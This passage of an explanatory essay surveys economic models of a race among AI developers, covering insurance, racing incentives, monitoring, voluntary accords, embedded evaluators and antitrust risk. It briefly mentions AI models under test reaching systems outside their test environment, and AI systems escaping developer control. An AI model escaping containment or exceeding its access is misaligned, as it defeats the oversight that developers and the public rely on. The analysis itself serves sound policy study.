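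There is evidence that such requirements can work. Judson Boomhower found that after Texas made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy, small companies produced less and their environmental record improved substantially. But insurers understood those costs well, and the costs were far smaller than those of an AI catastrophe might be. The reinsurer Swiss Re put the world's insured losses from all natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion, well under half the cover in the example.

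A smaller requirement would still be useful. With $100 billion of cover, halving the risk would save the firm $0.75 billion. It would therefore reject the $2 billion measure but accept one that did the same for $0.5 billion. Without insurance, it would reject both.

Trout recommends requiring AI developers to buy insurance from a single specialized insurer that covers only catastrophes and is preferably owned by the developers it insures. He would not let a developer use an insurer it owned alone, since it would then be checking itself. Weil also wants compulsory insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimated the risk would then have to convince an insurer before it could train or release a model. Compulsory insurance depends on the insurer's judgement, however, and a shared insurer that was too optimistic would make the same mistake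 about every developer.

### What insurers cover now

Insurers already sell policies for some everyday AI failures. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying out if a system does worse than its seller promised. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. Trout's employer certifies AI agents against a safety standard and arranges insurance for them. These policies can reward sellers for reliability, which customers also want and insurers can test fairly easily.

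Insurers are more cautious about larger and less predictable losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI. Insurers worry partly because a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, and they rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

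The leading developers have some insurance, but little compared with what they could owe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though some of its sources thought the figure was lower. Even $300 million is less than 2% of Meta's settlement. An insurer with so little at stake has limited reason to pay for a close inspection of OpenAI's models. If it did inspect them and refused to renew the policy, OpenAI could still release them, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to be insured.

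## How a race for first place draws resources from safety

Customers, investors, courts and insurers can all make safety more profitable, but speed may be even more profitable if the first company to build a very powerful AI system takes most of the profit. Researchers have modeled such races in several ways. They all assume there is an advantage to finishing first, as Askell and colleagues did in their more pessimistic scenarios, but they disagree about whether more competitors make the race more dangerous.

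### Skill, enmity and what rivals know

Askell and colleagues took the race to the bottom from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the measure of enmity used in the windfall clause example.

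If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides who wins. With a *μ* of 5, the best team can be up to 5 ahead of the worst in skill, but a team that abandons safety altogether gains only 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.) If a team lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. The cost is that its AI is less safe by *ε* if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

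*s = μ/(en)*

up to a maximum of 1. With a *μ* of 2 and an *e* of 1, two teams take no risks at all. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The formulas also cover teams that know more. In the table, *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1 for the fierce race, and *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5 for the milder race.

| What each team knows | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Milder race, 2 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
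|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

*Each figure is the chance of disaster.*

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, and a close runner-up is more likely in a larger field. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. With five teams the winner is rarely weak, so in the milder race five teams are safer than two.

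More information can also lower the risk. When skill and enmity both matter little (for example, when *μ* and *e* are both 0.5), two teams face a 67% risk if they know each other's capabilities, compared with 78% if each knows only its own.

In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every company ends up with a product and that any of these products can cause a disaster for everyone. Each company decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but beyond some unknown point they trigger the disaster, so the company with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for everyone. A company that is stricter than its loosest rival reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the companies therefore choose equally loose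 restrictions, at a level that depends only on the company that most wants to win.

Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with just two companies, at least if they value winning much less than survival. In the simplest version of the contest, a company with one equal rival raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points if it makes its product 1% stronger. A company with nine equal rivals gains only 0.09 points, so it has less reason to take the risk.

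### Racing for a prize with negative value

Polborn's next model suggests the opposite. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. One possible reason, suggested by Armstrong's model, is that a firm's safety work matters only if the firm wins, and it is less likely to win against more competitors.

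Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms still race when there are more, although AGI then has a negative expected value even for the firm that reaches it.

Suppose five equal firms are racing, and AGI has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. The winner gains $100 billion if AGI works, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, whoever caused it. Even a firm that was sure to win would expect to lose $20 billion. A firm that stays in the race has a one in five chance of winning, which is worth $8 billion, so its expected loss is $52 billion. If it quits and the others carry on with the same risk of catastrophe, it expects to lose $60 billion. So no firm wants to quit alone, even though all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

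Dziuda told UChicago Harris that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She and her co-authors think this helps explain why some executives invest billions in AI while warning about it and calling for regulation. In the example, a firm would be better off quitting if that cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points. A leading developer's departure might reduce the risk that much, though a small firm's probably wouldn't.

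In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Extra resources can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because developers spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms and improve it in a crowded one, and nobody has measured which kind of market the AI industry is. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In some cases, a cautious public developer would also help, since private firms may slow down in response.

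### Early release and waiting for a rival

A company with a finished product also has to decide how long to test it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release a product now or test it for one period first. An unsafe product causes an accident as soon as it goes on sale, and the firm then withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

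Suppose a safe product earns $100 million a period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm $450 million. Each product has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, and tests catch every fault. Firms that release at the same time split the market and the losses equally, while a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. The model gives these expected profits over both periods, in millions of dollars.

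| | The rival waits | The rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm waits** | 48 | 35 |
| **The firm releases early** | 51 | 43 |

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip the tests and earn 43 instead of 48.

If the first firm keeps only 60% of the market, a firm that releases early alone earns 44, so it prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to release early, it does the same, because it would earn 43 by releasing and 42 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. It resembles the cases in the 2019 game where enough trust would lead both companies to cooperate. If the first firm keeps only 55% of the market, both firms wait whatever they expect the other to do.

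Similar products make a race more likely. AI companies use similar methods, so their models may share the same flaws. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, and the rival will compete for the market in the next period. That makes it more valuable to enter the market first.

Shared flaws can also have the opposite effect, because each firm can learn from the other's accident. Suppose the two products are always both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 25%, tests catch 70% of faults, and the first firm keeps 55% of the market. If both firms release early, each expects to earn $19 million. If only one releases early, the other learns from that release whether its own product is safe. The firm that waits then expects to earn $34 million, and the firm that released early expects to earn $4 million. Both firms therefore wait, and each expects to earn $9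 million.

That delay is bad for the firms but could be good for the public, since firms bear only part of the harm. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm is large, the public usually does best if neither firm releases early.

Holding firms liable for harm helps only partly. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues calculate that the best liability is the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is what customers gain for each dollar of profit. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm, because it receives only half the benefit. When the firm has a rival, the same liability can still lead both to release too early. They therefore see a case for direct regulation, because governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of being first.

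The model depends on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That is more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### The contest and the hazard externality

A developer in a race has two reasons to go too fast. Speed can win it business from its rivals, and most of the added danger falls on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calls the first reason the contest and the second the hazard externality, and tries to work out how much each contributes to the excess speed.

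In one model of this race, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among its customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. More capability research shortens the takeoff, which leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, all three keep valuable businesses, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. Each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize if all three are level, but a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance.

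Suppose a one-month delay lowers a developer's expected value by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The developer accepts the delay only if it reduces the hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small, by at least 2.75%. Each developer controls only a third of the industry's hazard, so if all three took the extra month, the reduction would be three times as large, or about 8.3%. Racing developers therefore turn down any joint delay that would reduce the hazard by less than that.

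In symbols, *V* is the hazard that one more month of delay by everyone would remove. Racing developers stop speeding up when

*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule on research, all the developers slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. The best rule for them is the one at which *V = r*. They then accept any delay that removes more than 0.25%.

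| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% is less of a halt than it sounds, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the 69 months, 0.06% of a developer's computing power is more than all it had at the start. If the rule could delay takeoff by no more than a year, the best share would be 7.7%, and the risk would still be 47%.

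The common rule is the one that suits the developers best, without counting the public's losses in a catastrophe or its gains from getting better AI sooner. By Gan's formula, each developer's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the rule as in the race, so in this model companies that ask to be slowed down together could be acting entirely out of self-interest.

### How much the contest explains

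The common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. How much of that reduction is attributed to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the total reduction.

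The order in which Gan removes the two forces matters because each strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it adds will accept three times as much hazard for the same gain, including a better chance at the prize. Whichever force Gan removes first is also credited with the extra effect they have together. Neither order is more correct, so he also reports the average of the two.

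| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if Gan removes it before the hazard externality | 91% | 69% |
| The same, if he removes it after the hazard externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

At 25%, the hazard externality explains more than half of the gap on average. This result follows partly from Gan's method. He assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice. If speed is less dangerous, developers need less reward to choose it, so the contest comes out weaker. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, they would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a contest.

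The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are all assumptions in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5–10%, although Gan points out that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. The method also does not work if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The comparison of 18 months with 69 therefore illustrates how far competition could speed up development. A reader who doubts the assumptions has no reason to trust either number, but the way the two forces reinforce each other does not depend on those assumptions.

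### More developers, more safety research and open publication

In Gan's main scenario, more competitors make the race worse. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 53%. Four or five developers put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81%. Gan assumes that each new competitor brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. Both results conflict with Polborn's earlier model, in which each developer gains less from a small lead as the number of competitors grows. Whether a merger of two developers would make AI safer therefore depends on which model better describes their race.

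One developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that applies to all developers. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

Extra safety research also reduces risk less than one might expect, because safer systems make speed less dangerous and developers respond by moving faster. This matters for voluntary audits such as those in the White House accord of September 2026. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

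Gan finds one other way to slow everyone to the pace of the common rule. If each developer published all its findings about capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems and add to the danger in all of them. Each developer would therefore weigh the whole danger against the whole gain in time, as a common rule does.

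Real publication falls short of this. If a developer publishes late or keeps some of its research private, it regains a lead and a reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings too. A developer that expects the others to publish would gain by keeping its own best work secret, so someone would have to enforce the arrangement.

Partial sharing could even be harmful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is proportional to its lead. Sharing that brought all the teams level and then let them race would eliminate that lead, and the winner's safety with it. Gan gets the opposite result because the sharing never stops.

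### Would developers risk their own destruction?

In most of these models, though not Choi and colleagues', companies risk disasters that would destroy them too. Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, found this hard to believe when he was a PhD student at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he argued that developers would probably be careful because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He rejected the comparison with nuclear war, in which a country gains from being able to threaten the other side, because an AI disaster would also strike the country or company that caused it. Even if the United States and China believed that the first to reach AGI would "win the universe", Shah expected the prospect of extinction to make them much more cautious.

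Those models already include the developer's own destruction as a loss. In Gan's model, a catastrophe takes everything a developer has, and the developers still race. Each counts its own loss in full but ignores its rivals' losses, so it bears only a third of the risk it adds.

A developer that stops can still die in a disaster that a rival causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this argument furthest, concluding that a worse catastrophe is no more of a deterrent. The loss appears in a company's payoff whether it moves first or second, so it cancels out when the company decides on its timing. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

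The loss from a disaster cancels out only if a company's own choice doesn't affect the risk. If each AI system adds its own chance of disaster, a company that pauses reduces the danger to itself. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a loser's AI can also cause disaster, and disaster is likely enough, the only stable outcome may be for both sides to pause. In a model of two firms by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, a high risk likewise rules out perpetual racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, a harm to the racer that the usual prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

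Shah also raised a more serious objection to the models in the interview. He doubted that there would be a moment when someone could say "I've won the race", and expected a lead in AI to shift the balance of power only gradually. The models produce extreme risk-taking when a small lead decides everything. Suppose a company has one equal rival and values winning only 1% as much as avoiding disaster. If slightly looser restrictions would turn a 50% chance of winning into near certainty, the company would accept up to half a percentage point of extra risk. The rival then has the same reason to loosen its own restrictions slightly further, and the small steps add up. Polborn proves that if the advantage is decisive enough, every company drops its restrictions altogether, however little it values winning.

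If a small lead brings only a small gain, this process stops early. In Gan's scenario, making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, a large improvement but still far from safe. Shah could therefore be right that there is no finish line but wrong that developers will be careful enough.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people in a race behave this way by having them play a simple version in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each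 further round.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player with a 60% maximum who chose unsafe development half the time would have a 30% risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90%.

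In their main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han also found that the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after a rival had made one, other things equal. Players who were behind also seemed more likely to choose unsafe development. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is fragile, since it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

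The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The effect of a rival's choices is the stronger of the two patterns, and it fits the idea that one company's safety cuts lead to another's. It also fits the importance of trust in the 2019 game, because a player who has just seen a rival take a risk has less reason to expect caution next time.

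The experiment is a weak guide to how AI companies behave. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival. The players risked only their own winnings and could not harm bystanders or each other, so the game left out the hazard externality. They also made quick decisions alone, while a company has a board, lawyers, safety staff and years to reconsider. Companies might be more careful for those reasons, or less careful because the prize is so much larger.

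## Agreements, monitoring and trust between rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. It and a second paper that followed in September examine when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a contract or law requiring it.

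### Rivals that can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep improving a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A better product earns a firm more and its rival less. As long as the more advanced firm keeps developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both have stopped.

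A firm deciding whether to continue development for another month compares the percentage increase in its future profits with the risk of a disaster that would wipe them all out. Suppose a month's progress raises future profits by 2%, and the monthly risk of disaster starts at 0.5% and doubles every six months. If the firms do not compete for customers, both stop after 12 months, when the monthly risk reaches 2%. If they do compete, a month's progress also wins customers from the rival and may raise future profits by 4%. The firms could then continue for up to 18 months, which would raise the total chance of disaster from 12% to 26%.

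Competition makes the technology more dangerous here, but the race still ends. At 18 months, a firm would want to stop even if its rival were making no progress, which is the best case for continuing. A firm that stops then knows its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither ever continues past 18 months. They also calculate a minimum stopping time, about 16.5 months in this example.

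### Slow news and distrust

A firm that stops racing first falls behind until its rival notices, and the rival could still cause a disaster in the meantime. If each firm takes long enough to notice that the other has stopped, neither gains by stopping alone, so both can rationally keep racing until a disaster happens.

In the paper's main numerical example, a year of racing brings a 63% chance of disaster (if its rates are yearly). Endless racing is then stable only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. Even poor monitoring might therefore be enough to prevent it, if each firm is sure the other is rational. When firms would notice sooner than this, they do stop, but each would like the other to stop first, since the second to stop ends up with the better product. They may therefore overshoot the stopping point, though not by much if they would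 notice quickly.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. The next table uses the same example, with firms taking two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

| Trust | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They always race until disaster |
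| 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | They become less likely to race until disaster as trust rises, with a chance of at most 4% when trust is 50% |

These thresholds are low only because the technology is so dangerous. If a year of racing carried a 45% chance of disaster instead of 63%, the minimum trust the firms would need for stopping to be possible would rise from 9% to about 38%.

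Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because it affects the firms' two ways of stopping differently. One firm can stop first and count on the other to follow, which is safer if the other notices quickly. Or both can stop at the same moment, as if by agreement. Each is then tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other really stopped, and faster detection reduces the downside of this kind of cheating. The next table shows both effects when trust is about 8%.

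| Average delay before a firm notices | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 3 years | They may stop together at once or race until disaster |
| 1 year | They always race until disaster |
| 6 months | The chance that they race until disaster is at most 90% |
| 1 month | The chance is at most 38% |

Slightly better monitoring could therefore be worse than none for rivals that deeply distrust each other, though much better monitoring would help them.

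Unlike these firms, AI developers can restart a training run they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the stopping point is then no longer guaranteed. The threat to resume could prolong the race or persuade both firms to stop earlier. The danger might also persist after development stops, for example because the finished systems are dangerous. A firm would then have little left to lose if its risk of ruin was already high. It would compare its gain from continuing only with the *increase* in risk, so a severe but constant danger would not stop it.

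### Keeping to a safe pace

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause AI development at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. The firms can race at full speed or keep to the pace of safety research.

Suppose safety research can keep up with a firm only if the firm moves at half its full speed. A year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 30% and lowers its rival's by 25%. If both firms race instead of keeping to that safe pace, each gains half of the five-point difference, or 2.5% a year. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is below 2.5%, both prefer to race, and no promise to go slowly will last.

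A firm has more to gain from racing if its rival races regardless, because it then gets half of the 30%, or 15% a year. If the risk is above 15%, the firm does better to slow down, at least for a while, even if its rival keeps racing. Keeping to the safe pace is then stable, and racing all the time no longer is. Between 2.5% and 15%, both outcomes are stable. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but will slow down only if it expects the other to. Hassabis and Amodei described their position in much the same way.

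If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1% and 6%, because the firms would give up less by waiting for it. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers respond to better safety research by racing faster. The results differ because the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises with safety research.

The thresholds depend only on what the firms stand to lose. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would alarm most of the public, but both firms in the first example would accept it. In the model, both firms also estimate the risk to be the same. If one thought it was 1% and the other 10%, the first would race no matter what the second promised.

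AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the rival responds. In the example with thresholds of 2.5% and 15%, if firms discount future profits at 10% a year, the longest delay that still allows both to keep to the safe pace depends on the risk of racing.

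| Yearly risk from racing | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 3% | About 6 months |
| 5% | About 2.6 years |
| 10% | About 9 years |
| Above 15% | No limit |

Firms have to watch each other more closely when the race is less dangerous. These delays may be too long, because the model assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which AI models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

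### The 2019 factors again

These results most strongly support Shared Downside, the factor that makes joint defection harmful to the firms involved. In both papers, firms are generally more willing to hold back when the danger is greater. A danger that persists after they stop may not have this effect, because it can leave them with less to protect.

Monitoring affects two other factors. Quick detection reduces what a firm loses by being careful alone (Low Exposure), because its rival follows sooner. It also reduces what a firm gains by secretly speeding up (Low Advantage). Fudenberg and Koh's work therefore supports the 2019 paper's advice to be more open, but suggests that opening up in small steps could backfire when trust is very low.

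How much High Trust helps depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, two firms that trust each other completely will still race, since both prefer it. When the risk is very high, they need little trust to hold back. Trust matters most in between, where each firm would like to hold back but is afraid to do it alone.

### Nuclear inspectors and the chemical industry

The nuclear and chemical industries each tried to solve this problem after a disaster. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. INPO regularly sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade every plant. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, and the utilities' joint insurer considers them when setting premiums.

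Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could shut down the whole industry. Even so, peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made major changes only after the government regulator closed the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's management, and the company's top executives soon left.

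American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside inspections or serious penalties for members that ignored the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic emissions from American factories. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. Some companies may have joined to share in the programme's good name without doing the work. Other differences between members and non-members could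 explain these results, but the study does not support the claim that joining made a company cleaner.

Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that it made accidents at members' plants substantially less likely, but that members' toxic pollution rose compared with that of similar plants. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If that explains the difference, voluntary programmes are most likely to succeed where companies already have a selfish reason to be careful.

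### The White House accord

AI developers adopted a voluntary programme of their own on 29 September 2026. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls in the two-page text:

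1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the auditors' reports.

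The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text leaves open turning the four layers into law but creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

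The accord improves on the early version of Responsible Care by using outside auditors. But the accord sets no penalties and, as Gan notes, does not require companies to publish the results, so a company that ignores its auditor has little to fear from regulators or from rivals, who may never find out. INPO, by contrast, was backed by a regulator and could tell every chief executive which plants were performing badly.

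Gan mainly objects that the accord does not address speed. In his model, a developer that passes all its audits can still gain by getting ahead, so the accord does not slow the race. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they sped up in response. Even if the four layers became law, each company would still choose its own speed.

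Gan also doubts that a voluntary promise to slow down would last, because each developer would gain by breaking it. This follows partly from his assumption that each developer chooses its research effort once, for the whole period, so rivals cannot punish it later for breaking a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals can respond by racing too, and that threat can sustain a slowdown if they learn of the broken promise soon enough. The accord could help them do so if its regular meetings gave companies reliable information about each other's progress.

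### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors may be a better source of that information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

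OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine an agreed part of OpenAI's work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* names METR as an example of an embedded evaluator that could shorten or remove the delay before rivals learn about hidden progress. If two developers agreed to keep to a certain pace, an evaluator working at both could confirm that each was doing so without revealing how its models work. METR may be well placed to do this because it is now present at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

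But rivals benefit only if they learn what the assessors see. A company may most want to redact the results that are most useful to a rival, such as how far its newest internal model has advanced. A delayed report also gives a company more time to build a lead. Google, Meta and xAI would need comparable arrangements, since Anthropic and OpenAI cannot safely slow down without seeing what those companies are doing.

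Bank examiners also work for agencies that can fine a bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can publish a critical report but cannot stop a training run. Its findings may achieve little until someone with more power acts on them, as was true of INPO's findings before the shutdown at Peach Bottom.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

Arrangements that help rivals be careful can also help them exploit their customers. Suppose two developers, each with 50 million subscribers, plan to release better models and cut their prices from $20 a month to $15. If they agree to postpone these plans for six months and call the delay a safety measure, together they collect an extra $3 billion from their customers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of the delay was for safety.

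Companies have also agreed to hold back improvements that would benefit the public. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could likewise treat a common safety standard as a ceiling, so that none of them had to spend more on safety than the rest.

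On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers will have to show more than similar opinions, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must point to facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just to companies that behave alike. But a chief executive who says "I would slow down if my rivals did" is telling those rivals what he wants and on what terms. Such statements build trust in the game from the 2019 paper, but a competition lawyer can see them as an invitation to collude.

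Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust (competition) law so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, likewise offered on OpenAI's behalf to build voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support". He also wanted shared standards on when development should slow or stop, which are legally much harder to arrange.

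### Which agreements are lawful

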